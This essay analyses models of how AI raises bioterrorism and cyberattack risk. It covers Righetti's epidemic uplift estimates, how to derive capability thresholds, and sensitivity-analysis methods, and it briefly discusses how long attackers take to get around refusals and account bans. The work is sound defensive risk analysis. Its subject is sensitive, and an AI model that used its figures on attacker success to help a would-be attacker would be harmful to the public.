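| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Radicalization, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
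| Attacks per 1,000 years | 6 → 12 | 1.6 → 34 | 0.5 → 10 |

With AI help, the total rises from about 8 attacks per 1,000 years to 57. If each attack has a 20% chance of escalating into an epidemic, epidemics rise from 1.6 to 11 per 1,000 years, close to Righetti's simulated 0.15% and 1.05% a year. PhDs account for about three-quarters of the attacks at baseline and about a fifth once AI has helped everyone else.

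The trial would measure only the change in the graduates' laboratory success, which by itself raises the total from 1.6 to 4.7 epidemics per 1,000 years. Adding the assumed laboratory gains for the other two groups brings the total to 6.9, and adding the assumed rise in radicalization brings it to 11.4. With the changes added in that order, the measured change accounts for about a third of the added risk and the rise in radicalization for nearly half, so even a perfectly run trial would leave most of the increase to judgement.

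Righetti values each death at $8.75 million, following American government guidance, so the 12,000 additional deaths a year come to about $100 billion. He accepts that lower values are defensible. At $3 million, which also takes poorer countries into account, the total would be $36 billion. OpenAI's definition of severe harm refers to thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Righetti concludes that the scenario would meet this definition, though his estimates reach only the threshold for deaths.

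In another scenario, AI also helps to identify viruses that could cause an epidemic. Righetti raises the chance of escalation to 30% and deaths per epidemic to 10 million [0.1–100 million]. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3%, but median deaths reach 52,000 [about 4,000–985,000].

GovAI's web summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives different figures for the main scenario: a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, about 10,000 expected deaths and $120 billion in damages. The differences are small compared with the intervals, but anyone who quotes the study should say which version they are using.

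### Capability and willingness multiply

Righetti also changed some inputs alone, leaving everything else at baseline. Deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised the STEM graduates' laboratory success to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised their radicalization rate to 1 per million. When he made both changes, deaths exceeded 100,000.

At baseline, STEM graduates carry out 1.6 attacks per 1,000 years. Raising laboratory success tenfold increases that to 16, and raising willingness 33-fold increases it to 52. Raising both increases it to 520, or about one attack every two years. An analyst who tested each input separately and added the effects would find an increase of 64 attacks per 1,000 years, about an eighth of the joint increase.

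A radicalization rate of 1 per million is more than three times the top of Righetti's 90% interval for graduates, so by his estimates the case with more than 100,000 deaths is very unlikely. The same interaction appears in the less extreme main scenario, where doubling the graduates' radicalization rate doubles the effect of their improved laboratory success.

Whether AI would increase willingness at all is a matter of judgement. Righetti reasons that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to begin than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. That seems plausible, but no laboratory trial can test it because it is an argument about motives. One later reviewer of the model expected the largest jump in attempts to come from STEM graduates. Another considered raising the rate but decided that was too speculative, and two more made the same point.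 Righetti suggests that future work could link willingness to the chance of success in a formal submodel.

The added risk also depends on the starting level of willingness. An appendix to the study gives the chance that a given person seriously pursues epidemic terrorism in a given year as 1 in a billion [1 in 5 billion to 1 in 50 million]. The main model uses 1 in 33 million for STEM graduates, which is above that range. If the appendix's rate is applied to everyone except PhDs, and still doubles in the AI scenario, the risk added by AI falls to about a sixth of its former size.

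Righetti presents these variations as a basis for future sensitivity analyses. He varied laboratory success and radicalization for one group and did not rank all the inputs by their effect on the result.

### The operational row

The model's summary tables label the operational row as the share of people who "would still be caught" or stopped, but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed. Of the 33,000 PhDs who could do the laboratory work, 22,000 remain after the operational stage. That is two-thirds, which matches the table's 67% only if that figure is a success rate.

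The figure for STEM graduates also varies. The executive summary gives 33%, the results tables 26% and the prose 50%. The detailed table drops from 250,000 graduates to 100,000 at this stage, which implies 40%. Part of the variation may come from mixing medians and means. A lognormal with Righetti's interval of 10–70% has a median of 26% and a mean of 32%.

These discrepancies matter less than the uncertainty in the other inputs. Using 50% instead of 26% for both graduates and other people raises the chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario from about 1.1% to 2%, well inside the reported interval. The wrong label could do more harm because a reader might not notice it. Someone who took the executive summary's percentages as failure rates would calculate a baseline of 0.17% a year, almost the same as the correct reading gives, because the error halves the PhDs' contribution and doubles everyone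 else's. In the AI scenario, where PhDs account for less of the risk, the same mistake gives 2.4% instead of 1.4%.

### Eleven reviewers

In March and April 2025, six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) reviewed the model. Righetti chose experts whose published views differed. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters, whose opinions he did not know beforehand. He advised everyone to spend about five hours on the task and paid the experts $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400 each. All the reviewers worked from a draft that contained his reasoning. Each gave a 5th and a 95th percentile for every input, saw what the model implied and then gave a final estimate, which could differ from the model's. After seeing a summary of everyone's answers, they could revise their own.

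The median reviewer put the chance of an epidemic at 0.1% a year [0.01–1%] at baseline and 0.6% [0.1–3.3%] in the main AI scenario. Estimated deaths rose from 2,000 [100–68,000] to 8,000 [550–250,000]. Righetti describes these results as mostly matching his own, though somewhat lower in places, and the differences are small compared with the width of the intervals.

A capability threshold, though, depends mainly on the harm that AI adds, and there is less agreement about that. Righetti's medians rise by 12,000 deaths a year and the reviewers' by 6,000. The experts' medians, taken separately, rise by 2,000, from 5,000 to 7,000. The difference between two group medians is only a rough guide to what individual reviewers thought AI would add, but it suggests that the experts expected AI to add much less harm than Righetti did.

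The reviewers also disagreed about motives. Four argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to radicalize, and two argued the opposite. If PhDs were no more willing than STEM graduates, the baseline risk calculated from the table would fall by two-thirds, but the risk added by AI would fall by only about a tenth, because nearly all of it comes from the other groups.

Reviewers also objected to the model's structure. One could not estimate operational success given laboratory success because the two were too closely linked, and five doubted that the operational factor was useful at all.

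For several inputs, some reviewers' 90% intervals did not overlap, so at least one of those intervals must miss the true value. Righetti combined the answers by taking the median of the 5th percentiles and the median of the 95th percentiles. This gives a typical reviewer's interval, which need not widen when reviewers disagree more, so the group intervals leave out some of the disagreement. For example, if three people give intervals of 1–10, 10–100 and 100–1,000, the combined interval is 10–100, although their answers range from 1 to 1,000.

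Even so, the ranges widen from one step of the model to the next. The reviewers' combined interval spans about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for yearly deaths. Righetti attributes this to the fact that later estimates rest on more real-world assumptions. Multiplying uncertain factors would produce the same pattern. The reviewers had also seen the model's output before giving their final estimates. One of them complained that the process seemed to compound errors and that it was easy to lose track of one's own opinion.

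## Solving backward for the threshold, and how far it moves

Righetti started with a capability threshold and estimated the risk of crossing it. To derive a threshold from a limit on risk, an analyst runs the same model in reverse. Suppose AI changes only the share of science graduates who could make a virus in a laboratory. The added risk is the rise in that share multiplied by everything else in the chain, so dividing the permitted risk by everything else gives the permitted rise:

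**permitted rise in success = permitted added risk ÷ (actors × other probabilities × attempt rate)**

The attempt rate here is per person per year, which Righetti calls radicalization.

Take a limit of 0.1 percentage points of added epidemic probability a year, or one extra epidemic per thousand years. Koessler and colleagues give a maximum rise in probability as an example of what a risk threshold could look like, but this figure is purely illustrative, and the arithmetic below does not appear in Righetti's study. With his point values for graduates, it goes as follows:

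1. Of 20 million graduates, 0.03 per million make a serious attempt each year, which is 0.6 attempts a year.
2. If all of them could do the laboratory work, 26% would succeed operationally and 20% of those attacks would become epidemics. That is 0.0312 epidemics a year.
3. The permitted rise is 0.001 ÷ 0.0312 = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

Therefore, laboratory success could rise from 1% to 4.2% before the added risk reached the limit. Righetti's threshold is a rise of 10 percentage points, which would add about 0.31 percentage points of risk a year through this route alone, three times the limit.

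The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Permitted rise in graduates' laboratory success |
|---|---|
| Point values, with AI helping only graduates | 3.2 points |
| Radicalization ten times higher | 0.32 points |
| Radicalization ten times lower | 32 points |
| AI also helps PhDs and everyone else in the laboratory | 1.9 points |
| The same, and AI doubles willingness outside the PhDs | 0.6 points |

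The last two rows keep every baseline estimate unchanged and use the gains Righetti assumes for the other groups, scaled in proportion to the graduates' gain. If Righetti's assumptions are right, a developer who ignores the other groups' laboratory gains sets the threshold about 1.7 times too high, and one who also ignores the rise in willingness, which affects the graduates too, sets it about five times too high.

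All four inputs in the formula are uncertain. Dividing by an uncertain quantity spreads the result as much as multiplying by it, so the square-root rule for combining intervals still applies. With Righetti's intervals for graduates, the permitted rise is uncertain by a factor of about 15 either way, from 0.22 to 47 points. A system at the bottom of that range would barely help anyone, while one at the top would enable nearly half of all science graduates to make a virus.

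In summarizing his main scenario, Righetti estimates that the added chance of an epidemic is about 1 percentage point a year, with a range from 0.1 to 10. If the limit is 0.1 points, his 10-point threshold could be exactly right or 100 times too lax. His reviewers' estimates also imply different thresholds. The median superforecaster gave graduates a radicalization rate of 0.01 to 1 per million, and the geometric midpoint of that range, 0.1 per million, permits a rise of only about 1 point.

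### What the choice of units leaves out

Baseline laboratory success, which Righetti puts anywhere from 0.1% to 4%, is one of two very uncertain inputs missing from the formula. The formula doesn't need it because it gives the rise in percentage points, but the baseline matters if a company expresses the threshold as a multiple. A rise of 3.2 points is a 4.2-fold uplift if the baseline is 1%, but 33-fold if it is 0.1% and 1.8-fold if it is 4%. A threshold in points is therefore safer where the model works by adding successes.

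The threshold doesn't depend on deaths per epidemic because the limit applies to the probability of an epidemic. A regulator could instead limit expected deaths to 2,500 a year, which is equivalent if an epidemic kills 2.5 million people. But estimates of the death toll span a factor of 100, and including them widens the threshold's range from a factor of 15 either way to a factor of about 34, which puts the upper end above 100% success. A limit on the probability of an epidemic gives a better-defined threshold, though it treats an epidemic that kills 20,000 people the same as one that kills 10 million.

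### Thresholds already passed and thresholds out of reach

Sometimes the calculation gives an answer that no developer could use. If the regulator limits total risk, rather than added risk, to 0.1% a year, Righetti's baseline of 0.15% is already over the limit. The permitted rise is then negative, and no restriction on AI alone would bring the risk down far enough. Because his interval for the baseline runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, the regulator would not know whether the baseline was over the limit.

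Existing AI systems can also use up a limit on added risk before a developer tests a new model. At the higher radicalization rate, the limit allows the success rate to rise by 0.32 points. If existing systems had already enabled one graduate in 200 to succeed who would otherwise have failed, they would have raised the rate by 0.5 points, and we would already have passed a threshold measured from a world without AI. AI could also reach the limit without changing laboratory success. If it made graduates a little over four times as willing to try, the added risk would be 0.1 points.

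At the other extreme, the permitted rise may be larger than any system could produce. If the radicalization rate is 1 in a billion, a figure from Righetti's appendix, instead of 0.03 per million, the permitted rise is 96 points. To reach it, a system would have to teach almost every science graduate in the world. At 1 in 5 billion, the low end of the appendix's range, the permitted rise is 481 points, which is impossible.

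On those inputs, graduates' laboratory skill cannot add enough risk to reach this limit, but that doesn't make AI safe at every level of capability. PhDs could still add enough risk, as could the states and larger groups that Righetti leaves out.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, about 2% of the draws from Righetti's intervals will give thresholds that are impossible in this way. The analyst should record these draws as having no threshold, and should not average the rest, because the draws with the fewest attackers produce the largest thresholds and dominate the average. Even with impossible values capped at 99 points, the mean threshold is about 10 points, three times the median. A developer who adopted that mean would accept an expected added risk of about 1.2 percentage points a year, twelve times the limit, because expected risk depends most on the draws with the *most* attackers.

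### Steep curves and flat curves

So far the risk has risen in a straight line with laboratory success, so a tenfold error in an input has moved the threshold tenfold. Other relationships give smaller or larger movements. Suppose risk grows as capability to the power k:

**risk = c × capability^k**

where c combines all the other inputs. Setting the risk equal to the limit and solving gives

**threshold = (limit ÷ c)^(1/k)**

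A tenfold error in c therefore moves the threshold by a factor of 10^(1/k). If k is 2, so that doubling capability quadruples the risk, the threshold moves by a factor of 3.2. If k is 3, it moves by a factor of 2.2, and if k is 0.5, by a factor of 100. The threshold moves further on a flatter curve because capability has to change more to offset the same error in the other inputs.

The limit enters the formula in the same way as the errors. Making the limit ten times stricter lowers the threshold by a factor of 10^(1/k), so disagreement about acceptable risk also moves the threshold less when the curve is steep. If the curve is not a power law, the analyst can set k to the curve's slope on logarithmic axes near the point where it crosses the limit.

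Righetti suggests that willingness may depend on the chance of success, which would make his curve steeper. Suppose the graduates' radicalization rate rises in proportion to their laboratory success. Doubling success then also doubles the number of attempts, so k is 2. The permitted rise falls from 3.2 points to about 1.05. It is 0.15 points if baseline radicalization is ten times higher, and 4.7 points if it is ten times lower. This range spans a factor of about 32, compared with 100 on the straight line.

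That is still wider than the rule predicts, since a factor of 3.2 either way would span only a factor of 10. The rule describes total risk, but the limit applies to the risk added to a baseline. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough rise in capability, so a steep curve helps much less when the limit on added risk is strict.

The steepness also depends on how the analyst measures capability. In a rough check on his estimates, Righetti imagines a laboratory procedure with 14 hard steps. If a person makes a mistake on 3% of steps, a rate borrowed from surgery, the chance of completing all 14 is 0.97^14, or 65%. In this picture, the overall success rate is the reliability per step to the power 14. The thresholds from the straight-line calculation can then be restated:

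| Radicalization rate | Overall success at the limit | Reliability per step at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times higher | 1.3% | 73% |
| As estimated | 4.2% | 80% |
| Ten times lower | 33% | 92% |

The 1% baseline corresponds to a 72% success rate per step. A hundredfold range in the permitted rise becomes a range from 73% to 92% per step. The uncertainty about the risk is unchanged, even though this range looks far more manageable. An evaluator has to measure per-step reliability very precisely, because raising it from 80% to 82% raises overall success from 4.4% to 6.2%. Righetti also points out that the steps are unlikely to be independent, since someone who gets through the first ten is probably more skilled than average.

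A steep curve is therefore useful only if evaluators can measure capability precisely enough on the chosen scale. If the test is off by a few points, a threshold that moves by the same few points is no more reliable than one that moves by a factor of ten.

### A curve built from time and persistence

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) derives the shape of the curve from how long an attack takes and how long attackers will keep trying. Its model covers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts an attempt only if someone spends more than two weeks on it.

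Experts estimate two curves. The time-cost curve, p(t), gives the chance of success for someone who invests time t. The willingness-to-pay distribution, f(t), describes how much time attackers will invest. With *a* attempts a year and damage *D* per success, expected harm is

**R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers, patient and impatient. AI shortens the work and so changes p(t), and the uplift is the difference between the harm with AI and the harm without it. (The printed formula for harm without AI contains the with-AI curve, apparently by mistake, although the paper defines the correct curve just above.)

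Clymer and colleagues leave the values to experts, but Righetti's figures can be used to illustrate both curves. In his estimates, the number of people still trying halves each time the duration doubles. If a graduate's chance of success rises in steps, matching the median survey answers (0.8% at three months, 3.5% at six months and 7% at a year), and then stays at 7%, the average over all attackers is 1%, the same as his baseline.

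If AI lets an attacker do two months' work in one, a speed-up of 2, the average success rate doubles to 2%. A speed-up of 3 triples it, because each increase gives a chance of success to more of the people who give up early, and they outnumber those who persist. After that the rate rises more slowly, to 5.3% at a speed-up of 6 and 7% at a speed-up of 12. Any further speed-up has no effect, because at 12 even someone who quits after a month has done a year's worth of work.

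The illustrative limit allows a rise of 3.2 points, which this curve reaches at a speed-up of 4.6. If radicalization is only half of Righetti's estimate, the permitted rise is 6.4 points, and no speed-up can produce it. An error of a factor of two, well inside his tenfold interval, is therefore enough to eliminate the threshold.

The result is different if attackers lose patience faster. Suppose the task takes exactly 12 months without AI, and after the first month half of the remaining attackers give up every month. Only 0.05% last the full year. With a speed-up of 2 they need to last only six months, and 3.1% do, so doubling the speed multiplies success by 64. The table compares the two cases under the same limit:

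| Radicalization rate | Threshold if attackers give up slowly | Threshold if attackers give up quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times higher | 1.3 times faster | 1.3 times faster |
| As estimated | 4.6 times faster | 2.0 times faster |
| Ten times lower | Out of reach | 4.5 times faster |

If attackers are impatient, varying radicalization across its whole hundredfold range moves the threshold by a factor of only 3.4. Knowing how quickly would-be attackers give up may therefore be as useful for setting a threshold as knowing how many there are. Righetti's evidence on this comes from terrorist case studies and surveys, and he compares it with how long people keep to diets and gym memberships. Such data can show roughly how persistence declines, but they are weak evidence about the few people who would work on an epidemic weapon for months.

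The same calculation shows how strong the safeguards need to be. Clymer and colleagues add the time an attacker spends getting around refusals and account bans to the time spent on the work. If attackers are impatient, risk reaches the acceptable limit when an attack takes about 5.9 months in total. A system that cut the work to three months would therefore need safeguards that took another 2.9 months to evade.

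The model assumes that a fixed number of people attempt an attack each year and that AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, so it leaves out the extra attackers whom Righetti expects AI to attract. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They accept that some of its assumptions are false but argue that developers can make all of them conservative. They also warn that too much conservatism would mean "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

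### How much time a tenfold error is worth

Because AI capability also grows by large factors, a tenfold error can move the date at which AI crosses the threshold by only about a year. Suppose risk is proportional to a system's task horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes about half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Suppose also that this horizon doubles every four months. Growing tenfold then takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings, which is about 13 months.

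More generally, an error of a factor F moves the date by

**time shift = doubling time × log₂ F ÷ k**

The shift is under seven months if risk grows with the square of the horizon, and more than two years if it grows with the square root. If risk is proportional to the horizon, the factor of 15 either way for the graduates' threshold comes to about 16 months either way. The limits that Koessler and colleagues found for accidents killing 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000, or about five and a half years on the same assumption.

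On these assumptions, analysts who disagree tenfold about the number of attackers disagree by about a year over when stronger safeguards must be ready. A developer could allow for that by preparing the safeguards a year early, which is expensive but possible. If capability grew more slowly, with a doubling time of eight months, the same tenfold error would shift the date by more than two years. Faster progress therefore makes the error smaller in months, but also leaves everyone less time to correct it.

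The weakest assumption is that risk is proportional to the task horizon. A longer horizon on computer tasks may not help someone with manual laboratory work. Proportional growth also cannot continue for long, because a laboratory success rate that starts at 1% would reach 100% in fewer than seven doublings. In the time-and-persistence model above, the success rate levels off at 7%.

Harm may also lag behind capability. Clymer and colleagues argue that a developer could safely take a month to respond if someone found a way around all of a system's safeguards at once. In their simulation of this case, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still need time to complete their attempts. The argument depends on the developer noticing the problem promptly, and a threshold set ten times too high could leave the developer unaware of the danger for far longer than three months.

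### Saccharin and the virtually safe dose

Regulators of cancer-causing chemicals have faced a similar problem. A chemical's "virtually safe dose" is the dose at which the estimated added lifetime risk of cancer is negligible, such as one in a million. No practical experiment could detect a risk that small, so toxicologists gave animals large doses and extended a curve from the results down to the risk they were willing to accept.

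Suppose the test dose causes tumours in 10% of the animals. A risk of one in a million is 100,000 times lower. If risk is proportional to dose, the virtually safe dose is 1/100,000 of the test dose. If risk grows with the cube of the dose, it is about 1/46 of the test dose. Both curves fit the test result perfectly, but the cubic curve gives a virtually safe dose more than 2,000 times higher.

This disagreement mattered in the American dispute over the sweetener saccharin. According to *Sweet Truth* (1984), an article in the opinion magazine *Reason*, the Food and Drug Administration assumed that risk was proportional to dose and that people were as susceptible as rats, and it used generous estimates of how much saccharin people consumed. The agency's highest risk estimates were in the low thousands of bladder cancers a year. *Sweet Truth* argued that extrapolating in a straight line from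 high doses tends to overstate the risk by many orders of magnitude. Lowering the highest estimates by a factor of 1,000 would leave only a few cases a year.

According to California's environmental health agency, OEHHA, the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded in 1999 that saccharin causes bladder tumours in rats through a mechanism that does not apply to humans, because their urine has a different composition. It reclassified saccharin as "not classifiable" as a human carcinogen. The choice of curve had moved the estimates by orders of magnitude, but the rat tumours were a poor guide to human risk whichever curve the regulators used. Righetti's laboratory trial could mislead in the same way.

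The shape of the curve matters most when an analyst extends it a long way. The toxicologists in the example had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude of risk, whereas under the illustrative epidemic limit, the risk from graduates can rise to only 4.2 times Righetti's baseline estimate. Capability could then grow by a factor of 4.2 if risk is proportional to it, 2.1 if risk grows with its square, and 18 if risk grows with its square root. If the limit were 100 times the baseline, those factors would be 100, 10 and 10,000.

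## Finding which input drives the spread

With Righetti's figures, the permitted rise in graduates' laboratory success was uncertain by a factor of about 15 either way. Analysts use sensitivity analysis to find which input contributes most to that uncertainty. The methods range from changing one number in a spreadsheet to comparing whole distributions.

A version of the earlier hypothetical case with unequal ranges shows how they differ. At the median values, attackers make 200 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success causes $10 million in damage, so the median harm is $100 million a year. The inputs are independent and lognormal, and their 90% intervals now extend a factor of 10 either side of the median for attempts, 3 for the success rate and 30 for damage.

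### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to vary one input at a time from the bottom of its interval to the top, hold the others at their best guesses, and see how much the result changes. This requires only a range for each input. In the example, harm ranges from $10 million to $1 billion as attempts vary, from $33 million to $300 million as the success rate varies, and from $3.3 million to $3 billion as damage varies.

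Changing one input at a time ranks the inputs correctly, with damage at the top, but understates how large the harm could be. No single change takes the harm above $3 billion, while the 95th percentile of the product is about $7 billion. The method also ignores the shape of each distribution and any correlation between inputs.

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) describes changing one input at a time as the most popular practice in the literature and uses geometry to criticise it. The possible values of two inputs can be drawn as a square with the best guesses at its centre. This method gives points on a cross through the centre, all of which fit inside the largest circle the square can hold. That circle covers 79% of the square. With three inputs, the equivalent sphere covers 52% of a cube, and with ten inputs the share falls to 0.25%. An analyst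 with ten inputs therefore leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored, which Saltelli (2016) compares to total blindness about what the model does.

How much this matters depends on how the model behaves when several inputs take extreme values at once. If the model only multiplies its inputs together, raising attempts tenfold multiplies the harm by ten whatever the other inputs are. Most risk models are more complicated, because probabilities cannot exceed 100%, harm is summed over several groups of attackers, and people may become more willing to try as their chance of success improves.

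### Changing two inputs together

Changing two inputs at once shows whether they interact, as laboratory success and radicalization did in Righetti's model. In the example, raising attempts and damage together to the tops of their intervals adds $29.9 billion to the median harm, nearly eight times the sum of their separate effects.

This interaction disappears on a logarithmic scale, because multiplying by 10 and then by 30 always multiplies by 300. An analyst therefore has to decide whether to measure the spread in dollars or in orders of magnitude before asking how strongly the inputs interact.

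*A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009) argues that decision-makers need to know whether risk comes from individual factors or from factors acting together. It adds that when models are large and slow, analysts tend to go back to changing one parameter at a time. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. Four inputs form six pairs, while ten form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

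### Dividing up the variance

Sobol indices, which take their name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol, come from varying all the inputs at once. The analyst needs a full distribution for each input and usually thousands of runs of the model. For an input X and a result Y, the basic index is

**first-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)**

To calculate the index for an input X, the analyst fixes X at some value, averages the result over all the other inputs, and repeats this for many values of X. The index is the variance of those averages as a share of the total variance. If the inputs are independent, it is also the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of X. A companion measure, the total index, also includes the variance from every interaction involving X.

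In a product of independent inputs, the variances of the logarithms add up, so no simulation is necessary:

**share of X = variance of log X ÷ variance of log Y**

Because every interval here is a 90% interval, the analyst can use squared widths in place of variances:

1. In orders of magnitude, the intervals extend 1.00 either way for attempts, 0.48 for the success rate and 1.48 for damage.
2. Their squares are 1.00, 0.23 and 2.18, which add up to 3.41.
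3. The shares are therefore 29% for attempts, 7% for the success rate and 64% for damage.

The interval for damage is about three times as wide as the one for the success rate. Variance grows with the square of the width, so damage accounts for more than nine times as much of the variance. Learning the exact damage would cut the product's uncertainty from a factor of 70 either way to a factor of 13, while learning the exact success rate would cut it only to a factor of 61.

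However, variance is a poor summary of a very lopsided distribution. When outcomes are measured in dollars, the variance depends almost entirely on a few enormous ones, which happen only when several inputs are high together.

### Comparing whole distributions

Borgonovo's delta avoids this problem by comparing the whole distribution of the result before and after someone learns an input:

**delta = ½ × E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | X)| dy ]**

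Here f(y) is the distribution of the result and f(y | X) is the distribution once X is known. The integral is the area between the two curves, and the average is over the possible values of X. Delta is 0 if learning X never changes the distribution and approaches 1 if X determines the result. It is the same whether the result is measured in dollars or in orders of magnitude, and it still works when inputs are correlated. But the deltas of the inputs don't add up to 1, so they are not shares. They also don't show whether an input raises or lowers the result.

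The table gives all these measures for the example:

| Input | 90% interval, either way | Share of log variance | Share of dollar variance, alone | Share of dollar variance, with interactions | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 times | 29% | 0.8% | 86% | 0.20 |
| Success rate | 3 times | 7% | 0.1% | 36% | 0.09 |
| Damage | 30 times | 64% | 9% | 99% | 0.38 |

Every measure ranks the inputs in the same order, but the measures differ widely on how much each input matters. Interactions account for 90% of the variance in dollars, so the shares for each input alone make every input look minor. Delta makes the inputs look more alike than their shares of log variance do.

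### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used delta on nine models. The models covered attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states, and attacks ranging from phishing to disrupting infrastructure.

Each model calculates the expected economic damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The probability of success is the product of estimators' probabilities that an attacker completes each stage of the attack, assuming the previous stage succeeded.

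The models represent AI capability using two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. For each input, the team chose the more relevant benchmark and ordered five of its tasks by difficulty. Estimators then gave a value for the input if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given one. A test score therefore implies a value for each input and, through the model, a yearly loss in dollars. The link between scores and inputs is weakest for skills that neither benchmark tests, such as deceiving people.

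The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which has ten inputs. Each expert estimated every input for five tasks, giving a range with each of the 50 estimates. The experts then discussed their answers and gave a second set. Because this process takes weeks, the team used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. It gave five copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of different cybersecurity specialists to imitate, and one human expert checked their answers for implausible values.

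Each Monte Carlo draw uses one expert's estimates for every factor. If an expert is pessimistic about everything, those pessimistic estimates stay together in the same draw instead of being offset by other experts' estimates.

The models estimate risk in a world without useful AI, with the best systems of October 2025, and with a system that solves all the benchmark tasks. The 2025 systems raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and the more capable system raised it further. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

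### What drives the increase and what drives the uncertainty

A factor can account for most of the increase in risk but add little to the uncertainty. For example, if analysts knew for certain that AI would triple the number of attackers, that increase might account for most of the uplift without adding to the spread. Murray and colleagues therefore analysed contributions to uplift and to uncertainty separately.

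They divided the increase in risk among the factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among those who produced it. The analyst switches each factor from its value without AI to its value with AI, one at a time and in every possible order, and averages the change that each factor makes. When risk is a product of the factors, the order doesn't affect the change in log risk, so each factor's Shapley value is the logarithm of the multiple by which AI raises it. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and raises attempts per attacker by 20%, the success rate by 50% and damage by 10%, risk rises almost fourfold. The number of attackers accounts for about 50% of the rise in log risk, the success rate for 29%, attempts per attacker for 13% and damage for 7%.

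No single factor contributed the most in all nine scenarios. A factor that was crucial in one could be negligible in another, or even reduce the risk. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. In their explanations, the simulated experts mentioned that more attempts raise the chance of detection and that attackers lack the infrastructure for more attacks.

Some of these results probably come from the way the simulated experts answered. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell when attackers used the AI of 2025. The experts' explanation was that unreliable tools would hinder skilled operators. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates, and narrowing a skewed range lowers its mean. For a lognormal with a fixed median, narrowing the interval from tenfold either way to threefold more than halves the mean.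 Because the Shapley values use means, they can show a fall in risk when the experts were only more confident.

To study the uncertainty in total risk, Murray and colleagues calculated delta indices for the four factors at each level of capability. Fixing any one factor left much of the spread unexplained, and they conclude that all four contribute similarly. That conclusion doesn't follow, because in the hypothetical example above no delta exceeds 0.4, yet damage accounts for 64% of the log variance and the success rate for 7%.

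Drawing all the factors from one expert may also make the deltas look more alike. If high numbers of attackers usually come from a pessimistic expert, we can also infer something about the damage estimate from that number. The results still support the weaker conclusion that no single factor dominates, which would mean that studying one factor could not remove most of the uncertainty.

### How far the estimators can be trusted

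Sensitivity analysis takes the stated ranges as given. An expert who is overconfident about one input makes that input look unimportant, and none of the methods above can detect the mistake.

Murray and colleagues reasoned that an expert whose best guess is far from the group's should also give a wider range, and they measured how closely each expert followed this pattern. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without looking at it. Another gave identical estimates for every task, however difficult.

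In an earlier check, described in their companion methodology paper, Murray and colleagues sent a reviewer twelve baseline probabilities, three of which they had falsified. He objected to all three. This is encouraging about the central estimates, but the check involved only one reviewer and did not test the ranges.

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder. Part of the difference may arise because probabilities, unlike quantities, cannot exceed 100%. The methodology paper still suggests that settling disagreements about quantities should come first.

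The distribution of total risk widened almost everywhere as AI capability increased. The human experts' distributions also developed heavier tails, as might be expected when judging systems nobody had yet seen. The simulated experts showed no such pattern, and their uncertainty was lowest for the AI of 2025. The widening is a problem for anyone deriving a threshold, because a limit on risk may well lie where the estimates are least certain.

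In the ransomware scenario, which has estimates from both human and simulated experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. If two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is about 11 times lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could indeed differ by more than a factor of ten, with the humans' estimates higher. The other eight scenarios have no human estimates of uplift. The choice between human and simulated experts may therefore matter more than any of the four factors, but the delta indices don't include it.

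The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder task. That should be impossible, because the AI system in the question could solve all the easier tasks too. Their estimated risk therefore does not rise steadily with capability. An analyst working backward from the risk limit might find several capability thresholds instead of one, because the estimated risk could cross the limit, fall below it and cross it again.

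### Distributions with a ceiling

Murray and colleagues used beta distributions for probabilities, which keep every value between 0 and 1. For other quantities they used PERT distributions, which are beta distributions stretched between a minimum *a* and a maximum *b*, with a most likely value *m* and

**mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6**

The paper uses these distributions because their limits exclude impossible values and because a single family keeps the method simple. It mentions lognormals as an alternative for costs but does not use them.

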